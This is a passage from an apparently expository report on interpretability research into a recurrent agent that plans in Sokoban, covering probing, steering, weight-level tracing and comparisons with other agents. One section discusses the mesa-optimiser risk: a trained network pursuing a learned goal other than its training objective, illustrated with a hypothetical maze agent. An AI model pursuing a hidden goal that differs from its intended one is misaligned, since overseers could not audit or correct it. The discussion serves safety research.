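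In a test with corridors, the agent needed more thinking time when the corridor was longer. The agent starts beside a box that it can push straight onto a target, but this target is in the entrance to a corridor, and there is another box and target at the far end. An agent that considered only the immediate result of its next action would push the first box onto its target and block the corridor. Bush and colleagues made 80 levels for each of several corridor lengths. To solve at least half of them, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. In the longest corridors, the decoded walking route grew back from the far end, and the plan for the first box changed once that route had reached the entrance. This is good evidence that the agent uses the extra thinking steps to extend its plan. The network need not be comparing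 complete plans, though, since a mark that spreads from square to square would also take longer to travel down a longer corridor.

Bush and colleagues also changed the walls during play, which never happened in training. When they blocked a planned route with a new wall, the arrows moved to another route in all five of the examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows moved to it in three examples but not in two others. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network treats some routes as complete and stops working on them. An agent that kept comparing its route with the alternatives should have found the shortcut.

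### Steering the agent

The arrows might be a by-product that has no effect on the agent's moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues used the probe's own weights to change the activations. To make the network represent label k on a square, they added the weights for that label to the 32 numbers stored there:

g′ = g + w_k

This raises the probe's score for k by w_k · w_k, which is always positive. On the small board above, one could try to produce the seven-move solution by adding the NEVER vector on c2 and d2 and the UP vector on b2. The agent should then push the box up and along the top row if the network uses these labels to decide its moves, or right as before if it doesn't.

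The main test used two kinds of hand-made level, with 200 of each (25 designs, rotated and reflected). In the first kind, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short route or a long one. In the second, three boxes stand beside targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. Bush and colleagues added the NEVER vector to the squares of the short route at every move, and a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had taken the first step along it. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the test with vectors from random, untrained probes, scaled to about the same size.

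| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, but some must have worked far more often than others, since the standard deviations for the agent's route were 33 to 38 percentage points. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance on the short path can put the agent off it. The control is therefore essential, and it makes the box result much less impressive for the first layer than for the third. When Bush and colleagues left out the NEVER vectors, success fell, much more for the agent's route than for the box's. Success also fell when the vectors were too weak or too strong.

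All these interventions made the agent play worse than usual, but a further experiment makes it unlikely that they work just by disrupting it. Bush and colleagues built 200 more corridor levels. The agent solved none of them without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. This time they added a vector that represented either the agent stepping into the corridor or the first box moving out of the way. With these vectors, the agent solved levels that it otherwise failed, without any thinking steps. In the second layer, the agent vector was highly effective, while the box vector did no better than a random one. In the third layer, the box vector worked much better than the agent vector. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans in or just after the second layer.

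To follow the plan through training, they saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million and trained new probes on each copy, since the labels depend on how that copy plays. They counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels each copy solved when it had five thinking steps. The copies with the most readable plans gained the most from thinking, and so did those whose plans improved most between the first and fifteenth ticks. This fits the idea that thinking steps help by improving the plan. But much else about a network improves early in training, so two measures can rise together without one causing the other. The interventions are much better evidence that the plan affects behaviour.

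### Why a second team got different figures

Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes for nearly the same labels on their own DRC(3,3), using levels from the hard set. Each probe's input was the activations from all three layers, 192 numbers per square. The researchers left out the first five moves of each level because the plan was still forming. The probes' F1 scores were 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions. The box probe could predict over 90% of box movements 50 moves in advance.

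They also intervened in a more controlled way. Bush and colleagues added the same vector whatever the activations were. Taufeeque and colleagues first computed the probe's present score, h · p, where h is the activations and p the probe's weights for the chosen direction. They then made the smallest change that would raise this score to a fixed level α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − h · p)

With α at 30, a score of 12 rises to 30, and a score of 35 does not change. The intervention also sets the scores for the other directions to zero. The causal effect is the share of cases in which the agent's action changed accordingly.

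The revised paper gives these figures:

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box movements | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's movements | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average includes every direction in which the experimenters tried to send a box, even those that would have trapped it against a wall, and the agent tended not to make such pushes. The best-case figure therefore counts a case as a success if at least one of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box. Some of the gap between the two columns may thus reflect the network taking account of a push's consequences. Taufeeque and colleagues also offer the explanation that the network may have malfunctioned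 because they changed the activations on only one square, which contradicted the old plan still present on the others.

The figures for the agent's own movements are 90.1 to 98.8% for Bush and colleagues and 7.1 and 20.7% for Taufeeque and colleagues, but the two teams counted different things. Bush and colleagues repeatedly changed the activations on several squares as the agent played, and tested whether it completed a whole level by a route they had built into that level. Taufeeque and colleagues took positions from difficult levels, changed the activations on a single square, and tested whether the agent's action there changed to match. The first test requires more of the agent's later behaviour, but its boards always offer a good alternative. Neither set of percentages measures how strongly the plan controls the agent in general.

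The kind of level probably matters most. In the levels that Bush and colleagues made to test the agent's route, the agent only has to walk to the boxes, so a longer walk doesn't conflict with any plan for a box. On a hard level, the agent's route depends largely on which box it has to push and from which side. Taufeeque and colleagues found signs of this in their own toy levels. The agent-direction vectors decided which path the agent took when there was one box and two equally good paths, but the box-direction vectors had more influence when there were many possible routes. They conclude that the agent relies mainly on box directions and uses agent directions as a secondary guide, which agrees with Bush and colleagues' guess that the network plans the boxes' routes first.

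In one nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues imposed a direction for the box during the first four moves, and the agent followed it. When they stopped on the fifth move, the agent switched to a simpler route. The network evidently keeps revising its plan as it plays, so an experimenter usually has to keep intervening to make it follow a poor plan.

The same probes help explain why the agent walks in circles. On hard levels, the F1 score of the box plan was 51.1% when the agent began a loop, compared with 68.1% at the same point in episodes where it was not looping. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per move during loops and by 0.60 outside them. A poor plan has more room to improve, so the faster rise alone is weak evidence that loops help. In a separate experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The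 smaller this penalty was, the more often the agents stood still, while the total number of moves they spent standing or looping stayed about the same. This is better evidence that training favours looping because it gives the network time.

### Taking the network to larger boards

If the DRC has learned a general way of building routes, it should work on boards larger than those it trained on. Its convolutional layers can run on a grid of any size. Only the last part of the network, which turns the grid into a list of fixed length, requires a 10 by 10 board.

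Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this last part with probes that predict the agent's next move, and left the recurrent layers, which contain the plan, unchanged. The probes score each of the four moves at every square. To get a single decision, the researchers combined the average score, the highest score and the share of squares with a positive score. They fitted the few weights on 3,000 levels so that the combination would choose the same moves as the original network. It did so 77.9% of the time on medium levels.

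They tested the modified agent on levels designed by people:

| Size of level | Solved |
|---|---|
| Fits within 10 by 10 | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 (13%) |

The largest levels the network solved had three to four times the area of a training board, and more boxes. It was trained only on 10 by 10 boards with four boxes, so it must have learned something about building routes that does not depend on the size of the board. The fall from 45% to 13% is harder to interpret, because large levels designed by people are often more intricate too, and the replacement for the last part of the network makes its own errors.

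In a simpler test that separates size from intricacy, Taufeeque and colleagues built levels in which the agent must push boxes through zigzag lanes. As the board grows, the route gets longer but the puzzle stays the same. The agent solved every level up to 15 by 15 and none that were 16 by 16 or larger, no matter how many thinking steps it had. If it had only lacked time to search, enough extra steps would have let it solve the larger levels. The network may instead be unable to build or hold a route beyond a certain length.

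### A plan, but not yet a search

Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan that affects the agent's actions, but they did not find several plans for the same box held at once, or any values that the network used to choose between them. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down and to the right, and later showed it taking a different route. This change doesn't show that the network compared the two routes.

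The researchers also used probes to look for values that the network might assign to different plans. A probe of a whole layer explained 97.7 to 99.7% of the variation in the network's value estimate. If the network also stored a value for each possible route, those values might show up in probes of individual squares. These probes explained 41.0 to 79.2% of the variation, and the researchers saw no pattern that looked like the values of different plans. They think the whole-layer probe may be counting the squares that the agent will walk over, because every move carries the same penalty and the number of moves largely determines the return. The revised paper concludes, with low confidence, that the DRC(3,3) does not search.

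Bush and colleagues interpret similar evidence more generously and say the process resembles a parallel bidirectional search. The two teams disagree partly because Taufeeque and colleagues define search more strictly. They agree more about world models. Bush writes in *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, his summary of the research, that the network's memory does enough to play the role of a world model but is not a true one, because it doesn't approximate the game's full dynamics.

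The interventions show that the agent's moves depend on the arrows, but not how the network produces the arrows, so they cannot settle whether the agent searches. A network that extends and erases routes by a fixed rule, without ever comparing two complete routes, would also have plans that grow, change when they fail and respond to steering. To show search, researchers would need to find two routes for the same box in the activations at the same time, along with a separate estimate of how good each one is, and make the agent switch routes by changing one of those estimates.

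The probes used so far are poorly suited to finding this. Each square gets one of five labels, so the decoded map cannot show two rival routes that leave a box in different directions. A probe can also detect only what the experimenter thought to label. When Bush tried the same method on another game, Mini PacMan, he found little sign of the agent approach direction and had to look for a different label. A negative result is also weak evidence, because a network may hold information in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

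Even a high probe score may reveal very little about how well the network can use the information recovered. Taufeeque and colleagues could predict which box the agent would move next with an F1 of 74.2%, but changing that information altered the agent's behaviour in only 5.5% of cases. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) gives another example, from agents that do have an explicit learned model. On PushT, a simulated task in which the agent has to push a block into position, four versions of the model had nearly identical scores on linear probes, but their success rates ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%.

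Separate probes can also hide how pieces of information are related. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) studies a Transformer that predicts moves in a board game, and adds probe vectors to change the network's representation of the board, much as Bush and colleagues did. Its linear probes use a separate vector for each square and colour, but the study finds that these vectors share structure. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read the DRC's plan without probes, directly from individual channels of the hidden state, which made it possible to trace the weights that produce the plan.

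## Tracing the planning algorithm in the weights

The probe experiments did not show how the DRC(3,3) produces its arrows. To find out, Taufeeque and colleagues took the network they had trained for their 2024 paper and looked for the weights that start, extend and erase each route. They released a first version of this work in 2025 and presented a revised one at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They describe the work as a partial reverse-engineering.

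### Channels that hold the plan

The researchers inspected all 96 of the network's hidden-state channels and found that many of them, which they call path channels, each represent movement in a single direction. A path channel is highly active on the squares from which a box or the agent will later move in that channel's direction. The earlier probes added up information from these channels.

| Group | Channels | What they mark |
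|---|---|---|
| Box-movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one direction |
| Agent-movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's very next move |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. They are hard to spot at first because many are offset from the board by a square or two, and some use negative numbers to mark future moves.

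To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activation from object positions on the board and the moves that the agent and boxes later made. For the box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activations, compared with 0.21 without the future moves. The unlabelled channels reached 0.40, not far below the 0.48 of the combined path channels, so some of them may well also hold part of the plan.

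Bush and colleagues had read the plan from the cell state, but the hidden state turns out to matter more. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state with its average value at the start of every move, the solve rate fell by 21%. When they did the same to the hidden state, the network solved nothing. They could therefore simplify the network's update rule by treating the old cell state as a constant, μ:

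h ≈ o × tanh(μ + i × j)

Here h is a channel's activation on one square, and i, j and o are gates that the network computes from the picture and from nearby activations. Because i and o can be negative, a path channel can hold negative as well as positive numbers, and the network uses the negative ones to erase routes.

### One box and two equal routes

One of the researchers' test levels offers a box two equally good routes to its target, one that starts by going down and one that starts by going right. This small board, with walls all round it, has the same structure:

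| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | player | | | |
| 2 | | box | | |
| 3 | | | wall | |
| 4 | | | | target |

Each route takes four pushes. For the down-first route, the box-down channel should be active on b2 and b3, and the box-right channel on b4 and c4. For the right-first route, the box-right channel should be active on b2 and c2, and the box-down channel on d2 and d3. The routes conflict on b2, where the box can go only one way.

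The network first turns the picture into short route fragments. The part that reads the picture is linear, so the researchers could combine its filters with the next one into a single 9-by-9-square filter that shows which objects activate which path channel. A box activates squares ahead of it in the channel's direction, and a target activates squares behind it. On the small board, the box would start one fragment running down from b2 and another running right. The target would start one at d3 in the box-down channel and one at c4 in the box-right channel, because a push from either square would move the box to d4.

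Plan extension kernels, which are 3 by 3 filters between path channels, then lengthen the fragments. Linear kernels continue a route in a straight line, one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Turn kernels pass a route from one direction's channel to another's. If D and R are the activations of the box-down and box-right channels, the idealised pattern for square b3 is roughly

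new D(b3) = a × [D(b2) + D(b4)] + t × [R(a3) + R(b4)]

where a is the weight of the linear kernels and t the weight of the turn kernels. (The formula leaves out the gates and the box-left channel.) D(b2) appears because a box pushed down from b2 lands on b3 and could then go down again. R(b4) appears because a box that has to go right from b4 could get there by a push down from b3. The other two terms work in the same way. The weights thus encode what a push does to a box's position, which is the part of a transition model that Taufeeque and colleagues report. Since a is larger than t, a route usually carries straight on until something stops it, and only then turns.

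On their own, these kernels would extend a route past its target or into a wall. The network prevents this by adding negative activation to the path channels in those places, partly from the picture and partly from the entity channels. In one example, a route to the right extended onto the squares of the box and the target, and the negative activation cancelled the extension.

Both routes on the small board are now complete. The network chooses between them with what the researchers call a winner-takes-all mechanism: path channels for different directions reduce each other's activation on the same square through the weights between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the box-down channel starts at 0.6 on b2 and the box-right channel at 0.5, and that each channel's activation drops by half of the other's at every step. After one step they are at 0.35 and 0.20, and after two at 0.25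 and 0.025. At the third step, the box-right channel falls below zero.

In the real test level, both routes started with similar activations, and the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other by the second move. When the researchers set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. The network can therefore hold two routes for one box at once, which the earlier probes could not have shown.

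The network then converts the box's route into a move for the agent. Kernels copy each mark in a box-down channel to an agent-down channel one square higher, where the agent has to stand to push. On the small board, that square is b1. The agent-movement channels have their own extension kernels, which connect that square with the agent's position. Four of the next-action channels then pick out the move marked on the agent's square, and four more spread it across the board for the output layers to read. Once the agent has moved, the new picture adds activation of the opposite sign at the agent's new position and deletes the completed move from the plan.

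### Dead ends and later moves

The extension kernels also erase routes. A kernel that passes positive activation to the next square passes negative activation in the same way, so negative activation at a wall can travel back along the route that ran into it. For example, if d3 were a wall, the right-first route would fail after two pushes. Negative activation would spread from d3 to d2, then to c2, and the network would select the down-first route at b2.

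Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on a 20 by 20 level. A route growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, because the linear kernels are stronger. It turned at one wall and ran into another. Negative activation then spread back towards the junction and weakened the first branch, and the route grew along the other branch until it met the route from the box. When they forced the activation at the second wall to be positive, the network produced a route straight through it.

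They ran the same test on cases from 512 levels where a route lost more than half of its activation in one step, next to a square with negative activation. Making that square's activation positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term path channels, but in only 48.9% in the short-term ones. The researchers think the short-term figure is lower because negative activation in those channels also takes part in the winner-takes-all competition and helps the agent avoid pushes that make a level unsolvable.

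Short-term channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels predict those from about ten to fifty steps ahead. Having both allows the network to plan two different pushes from the same square. Suppose one box has to go right from a square and another box later has to go down from it. If both pushes were in short-term channels, one would suppress the other. The long-term channels are not subject to this suppression, so the later push can be stored there. The short-term box-right channel keeps a gate of the short-term box-down channel nearly closed until the first push is made. The gate then opens, and the stored push moves into the short-term box-down channel. The plan therefore represents the order of pushes, but only roughly, as sooner or later.

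### Testing the account

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing their memory should do more damage than erasing the memory of other channels. On medium levels, Taufeeque and colleagues zeroed the value that a channel carried over from the previous move and let the network recompute it from one observation and the remaining channels.

| Channels reset | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
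| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The last row is the fair comparison, because resetting more channels would probably do more harm whatever they contained. The network still solved a good share of the levels without any memory in its path channels, so it can presumably rebuild much of a plan within a single move. The other channels also matter. According to the researchers' informal notes, removing one entity channel changed what happened on 18 of 20 levels.

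They also edited channels in 10,000 positions to make the agent take a different action. They counted a success if the agent took any one of the alternative actions, as in the best-case figures for their earlier probes.

| What the researchers changed | Success with channels | Success with earlier probes |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |
| Both | 88.1% | – |
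| Next action, on the agent's square | 98.9% | – |
| Next action, on the whole board | 99.7% | – |

The figures near 100% are weak evidence of planning, because the next-action channels are the last stage before the output and an agent that didn't plan could have them too. More importantly, the box-movement channels control behaviour slightly better than the probes did, although nobody trained the channels to predict anything for the experimenters. The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers didn't restrict the test to those moments, so 53.2% probably understates their effect.

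The most convincing test is a repair to the network. The network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 because activation in the path channels fades as a route gets longer. On one 40 by 40 level, the route died out after 10 to 15 squares. If each square kept 80% of the previous square's activation, for example, only 4% would be left after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the 80% to 96%, leaving 54% after the same distance.

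Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2, and the network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, as well as the 40 by 40 level. The main text gives the factor for the 40 by 40 level as 1.4, but an appendix gives it as 1.2 and shows a case in which 1.4 trapped the plan in a loop. The repair worked on only a few kinds of hand-made level and fails on much larger ones. But they derived it from their explanation of the failure, and a badly wrong explanation would have been unlikely to lead to a repair that worked.

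Much of the network remains unexplained, including the 21 unlabelled channels. Many individual kernels differ from the idealised patterns, which are clearest in averages over many kernels, though most of those that differ do so only by a shift or an extra square or two. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The researchers can't say how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Sometimes it pushes the first box part of the way, moves the second, and then returns to the first, which shortens the agent's walk.

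This last gap is serious, because on difficult Sokoban levels much of the problem is moving the boxes in an order that doesn't block any of them. The account explains much better how the network finds a route for one box than how it coordinates four. The researchers also tried pruning, automated circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders, which are more automatic methods commonly used to study neural networks, but found that none worked well enough here to fill the gaps.

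### How it differs from textbook search

Bush and colleagues had already noted "similarities to bidirectional search". Taufeeque and colleagues list four components that a search algorithm needs, and the DRC has a counterpart to each, but in a different form.

| Component | Textbook bidirectional search | DRC(3,3) |
|---|---|---|
| State | A complete board for every situation considered | The current board, plus marks for future moves on individual squares |
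| Transition model | Gives the whole board that follows an action | Marks the square where a moved box or agent would be |
| Choice of what to extend | Takes candidates from a list, one at a time | Extends all routes at once, straight on before turning |
| Choice of plan | Compares the costs or scores of plans | The strongest activation on a square suppresses the others |

The difference in how they represent states has the largest consequences. When a textbook search evaluates pushing box A into a corridor, it creates a board with A in the corridor, so the way is blocked for box B in any later step of the search. The mechanism described for the DRC doesn't represent whole future boards. Each box has its own route, and routes affect each other through activations on the same or nearby squares. Storing separate routes takes far less memory than storing whole boards, because routes need only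 a few marks on each square, but it makes conflicts between boxes harder to detect in advance. The corridor experiments showed that the network does detect some of these conflicts, but the account of its weights doesn't yet explain how.

The researchers have become more cautious about claiming a value function. The title of their first version claimed a "transition model and value function", and its text argued that a path channel's activation works like a value because information about a route's prospects spreads along the route and the network selects the most active route. The ICLR version has a different title, and its abstract claims only "part of a learned transition model" and doesn't mention a value function. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues' conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, refer to "sort of a value function".

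The weaker wording fits the evidence better. A value function estimates how good a situation is, whereas the activation of a path channel also indicates where a box will go. The strength of that activation depends on how far the route has had to spread, how often it has turned and whether it has met an obstacle. In the level with two equal routes, the network drops one of two rival plans, but this does not show that it separately estimates how good each plan is.

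### Is the network a mesa-optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues also claim to have found a mesa-optimiser. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) coined this term for a trained network that is itself an optimiser, meaning a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal algorithm, not its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer, not the cap, did the searching.

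The idea matters for safety because a network is trained on one objective, and a mesa-optimiser may end up pursuing another. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to head for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which until it met a blue door. If the agent had learned the wrong goal, being able to search could make it very competent at reaching that goal.

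They also offered a rough model of when training should produce such networks. Let P be the total amount of optimisation that training performs, and N the number of different situations the network must handle, each of which needs its own policy. Let x be the optimisation that the network performs for itself when it acts, and f(x) the training effort needed to produce a network that can do this. Training then favours the x that maximises

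(P − f(x)) / N + x

In a toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, effort spent on ready-made responses is divided among all N situations, but a network that searches can apply its full x to each one. If f(x) were x², the best x would be N/2, so more variety would favour more search. They also expected memory to help, as in recurrent networks. A recurrent network trained on 900,000 different levels is therefore a natural place to look for search, although Sokoban levels share many rules and do not each need a separate policy.

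*Pacing Outside the Box*, a 2024 post from FAR.AI, presented the network as a clear-cut mesa-optimiser before there was evidence from the weights. FAR.AI is the research organisation where Taufeeque and his colleagues work. The post's main reason was that the network performed better when given more time to think. One reader asked whether the network might simply be using the extra time to process the current board in more complex ways, as a deeper network would, without any search. Another doubted that the network would behave like something that maximises a utility. The second objection is harder to answer, but the later work goes a long way towards answering the first, since it shows that the network uses its time to extend routes, erase those that fail and choose between those that remain.

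Whether the DRC searches depends on how strictly search is defined. It considers at least two routes for a box and keeps the more active one, so it meets a loose version of the researchers' definition. But a loose definition also admits very simple systems. *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends* describes an earlier FAR.AI experiment on a network that had learned to draw the path through a maze. The network appears to mark the dead ends and spread those marks back to each junction until only the right path is left. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is too narrow to teach much about more capable systems. These mazes have only one path between any two points, so the network never has to compare solutions. The DRC has a better claim to being called a search algorithm because it compares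 routes and accounts for the effects of pushes when it draws them.

The requirement of an explicit objective is harder to meet. To find out what the activations measure, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box could take a path of length 13 or 7. They started the network with all but the last two squares of each path already drawn. Both paths reached the target, but the longer one arrived with the higher activation, and the network kept it and erased the shorter one. When they left three squares to draw on the longer path and two on the shorter, the network kept the shorter one.

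The researchers conclude that the value encoded in the path channels doesn't include path length, although every move was penalized in training. The network usually picks short routes anyway, because activation spreads one square at a time and a short route tends to connect first. The test used a single level with an artificial starting state, which the network might never reach by itself, but it distinguishes this timing effect from a score that favors short routes, which ordinary play cannot do.

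The network's value estimate does reflect the penalty for moves, and the researchers think the network probably computes it by counting active squares in the path channels. So the network seems to calculate the estimate closest to its training objective from a plan that a cruder mechanism selects.

Taufeeque and colleagues treat the missing path length as a harmless example of a learned objective that differs from the training reward. It could equally be a shortcut in pursuing the same objective. A driver who always takes the first route that comes to mind may drive further than necessary without having that as a goal. Showing that the objective differs would require a case in which the network consistently works towards an outcome that the reward does not favour, as the agent in the mazes would if it walked past blue doors to reach red objects. The path experiment shows only that the network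 sometimes uses a worse way of getting a box onto a target.

In a modest sense, the network pursues a goal. It gets boxes onto targets on boards it has never seen, and it finds another way when one is blocked. On a strict reading of the 2019 definition, it probably isn't a mesa-optimiser, because the researchers have not found an objective that it represents separately and uses to score plans. That reading may be too strict, since it might exclude people, whom Hubinger and colleagues give as an example of mesa-optimisers. They also say that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

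Whether anyone could find and change the network's goal matters more for safety than what the network is called. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that researchers will be able to find, audit and correct the goals of language-model agents, if those agents search internally. In the DRC, the goal of getting boxes onto targets seems to be spread across the filters that start routes at targets, the negative activation that stops routes there, and the weights that let a connected route suppress competing routes.

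## Checking whether the finding holds outside one network and one game

The DRC's board-shaped memory suits Sokoban unusually well, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether "a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment". Researchers have also studied the internals of model-free agents that navigate buildings, forage for food, play team video games and sort numbers. Most of these studies found information about the environment in the agent's activations, but the evidence that an agent forms a plan and acts on it is much weaker outside Sokoban.

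### Other networks on Sokoban

Bush and colleagues repeated their probing and steering experiments on two more DRCs. The DRC(1,9) runs one layer nine times per move, and the DRC(9,1) runs nine layers once, so both do as much sequential computation as the DRC(3,3). After 100 million moves of training on reward alone, the DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels and the DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%.

In both networks, probes predicted the box and agent directions much better from the activations than from the raw board, and the decoded plan became more accurate during thinking steps. Adding the probes' vectors also steered both agents. Five thinking steps let the DRC(1,9) solve only 0.8% more medium levels, so someone relying on that behavioural test alone might have wrongly concluded that it had no plan.

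The DRC(9,1) gained 5.3% from the same five steps. It is the more important case because, with one tick per move, it is an ordinary recurrent network. Probes could read its box directions well only at layers 6 to 8. Steering a box worked far better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probe at layer 8 was slightly more accurate. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network represents the boxes' routes at several layers but changes them at only one. Intervening only where the probe scored best would therefore have underestimated the plan's effect on the agent's behavior.

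A ResNet is a harder test because it has no memory and must work out any plan from scratch at every move. Bush and colleagues trained a 24-block convolutional ResNet for 250 million moves and probed it after each block. Box directions became easier to decode up to about the tenth block, and agent directions up to about the sixteenth. This again suggests that the network works out the boxes' routes before the agent's. In one level, the plan decoded from the first block had two boxes going to the same target, but in later blocks one of them went elsewhere. By the tenth block, the network had a successful plan in two of the four levels the researchers show.

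Steering the ResNet worked very well after the first block, although the probes were less accurate there than in later blocks. Bush and colleagues think that the network forms a rough plan in this block and refines it afterwards. A vector added so early may instead change how later blocks represent the board. For example, the NEVER vector might make the short route look like a wall, since neither boxes nor the agent ever enter walls. The network would then be responding sensibly to a different board, which doesn't require a plan. At later blocks, steering worked better for the agent's route than for the boxes' routes, which would be expected if the network had already computed the boxes' routes by then.

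These experiments make it likely that several kinds of network learn to plan in Sokoban from reward alone. They provide less evidence about world models, because they did not trace how the weights represent the effects of a push.

### The same network in another game

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, again on reward alone and for 250 million moves. The agent has to eat all the food in a randomly generated 13 by 13 maze while ghosts chase it. If it eats a power pill, the ghosts flee and it can eat them for the next 20 turns.

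The researchers could hardly decode the agent approach direction here, but after some experimentation they could decode which squares the agent would visit within the next 16 moves. These squares tended to form connected paths, often leading to a pill or to a ghost the agent could eat. Large parts of the path changed during the game. The 16-move limit is probably only a rough approximation of what the network represents, since the paths seemed to end at something worth reaching rather than after a fixed number of moves.

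The researchers did not try to steer this agent, so they found what may be a plan but have no evidence that it affects the agent's moves. They also chose the label after others had failed, so a good score is weaker evidence than it would be for a label chosen beforehand.

The choice of label mattered a great deal when AI systems tried to repeat the Sokoban research. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave several automated research systems a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it formed plans. They divided the original study's findings into 11 parts, withheld them from the systems, and blocked internet access. Their own system, Station, in which several AI agents choose their own lines of research, recovered 75.8% of the findings on average. The other systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. Their records suggest that they picked unsuitable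 things to probe for early on, which hindered all their later work.

The other systems ran on the same AI models as Station or similar ones, so the gap probably reflects their research methods. The agent they examined had a plan, but most of the systems missed most of the evidence for it. Even Station did not discover that the agent builds routes from both the boxes and the targets.

### Maps in the memory of navigating agents

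In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train agents to reach a point at a given distance and direction. The agents sensed only their own movement, and they used ordinary recurrent networks with nothing built in for making maps.

The agents reached their goal about 95% of the time in new environments. They drew on about 1,000 steps of past experience, which helped them follow walls, detect collisions and take shortcuts. Their memory contained maps of the surroundings, as well as neurons that respond to collisions. Since the input contained no map, the agents must have built these maps from their own movements.

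Li and colleagues cite these maps as an example of a world model, but they use the term more loosely than this report, which classes the maps as state representations. The shortcuts show that the agents use their memory. To show that they use the map itself, researchers would have to change a wall in the map and see whether the agents take a different route.

A more recent study suggests that reward alone doesn't always produce even this much. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents to survive in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. Each agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it and gets reward for keeping its health, food, drink and energy above half. In each new arena, the agents first explored in widening loops, then went straight back to places where they had found food. They preferred places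 where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators.

Linear decoders could read the agent's position relative to its starting point from the network's recurrent state. They could also predict where it would be 50 to 100 steps later, better than chance. The paper's abstract says that planning-like behaviour can arise "purely through emergent dynamics". However, these agents had a training target besides reward. The network also had to output its own position, and training penalised the error:

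extra loss = W × (distance between predicted and true position)²

W is the weight on this target. When the researchers removed the target, the decoders did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. Reward alone had not led the network to store the agent's position in a form that a linear decoder could read, even though a position is much simpler than a plan.

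Even with the extra target, the predictions of future position are weak evidence of planning. An agent near the eastern edge of a bounded arena can hardly go anywhere but west, so its current position partly predicts where it will go next. The baseline, which used the average distance agents travel, does not account for this. The agents' choice of where to return shows they remember useful information about each place, but a memory-based habit could produce the same choices, as in the two-step task.

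In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) studied a physical robot over 262 runs in a real building. They had trained it with a model-free method, again with an extra target, this time the position of the goal. They could decode from the robot's memory both the nearby layout and where the robot was about to go. They also erased the memory, which tests whether the robot needs it but not which of its contents the robot needs. They found fairly precise plans over a short distance but no correct long-term plans.

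### Forecasts in team games

Some striking claims about long-term planning concern OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base, and a game lasts about 40 minutes. OpenAI Five used a separate LSTM for each of its five characters and learned by playing against current and past versions of itself. The training was model-free and, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), took 180 days.

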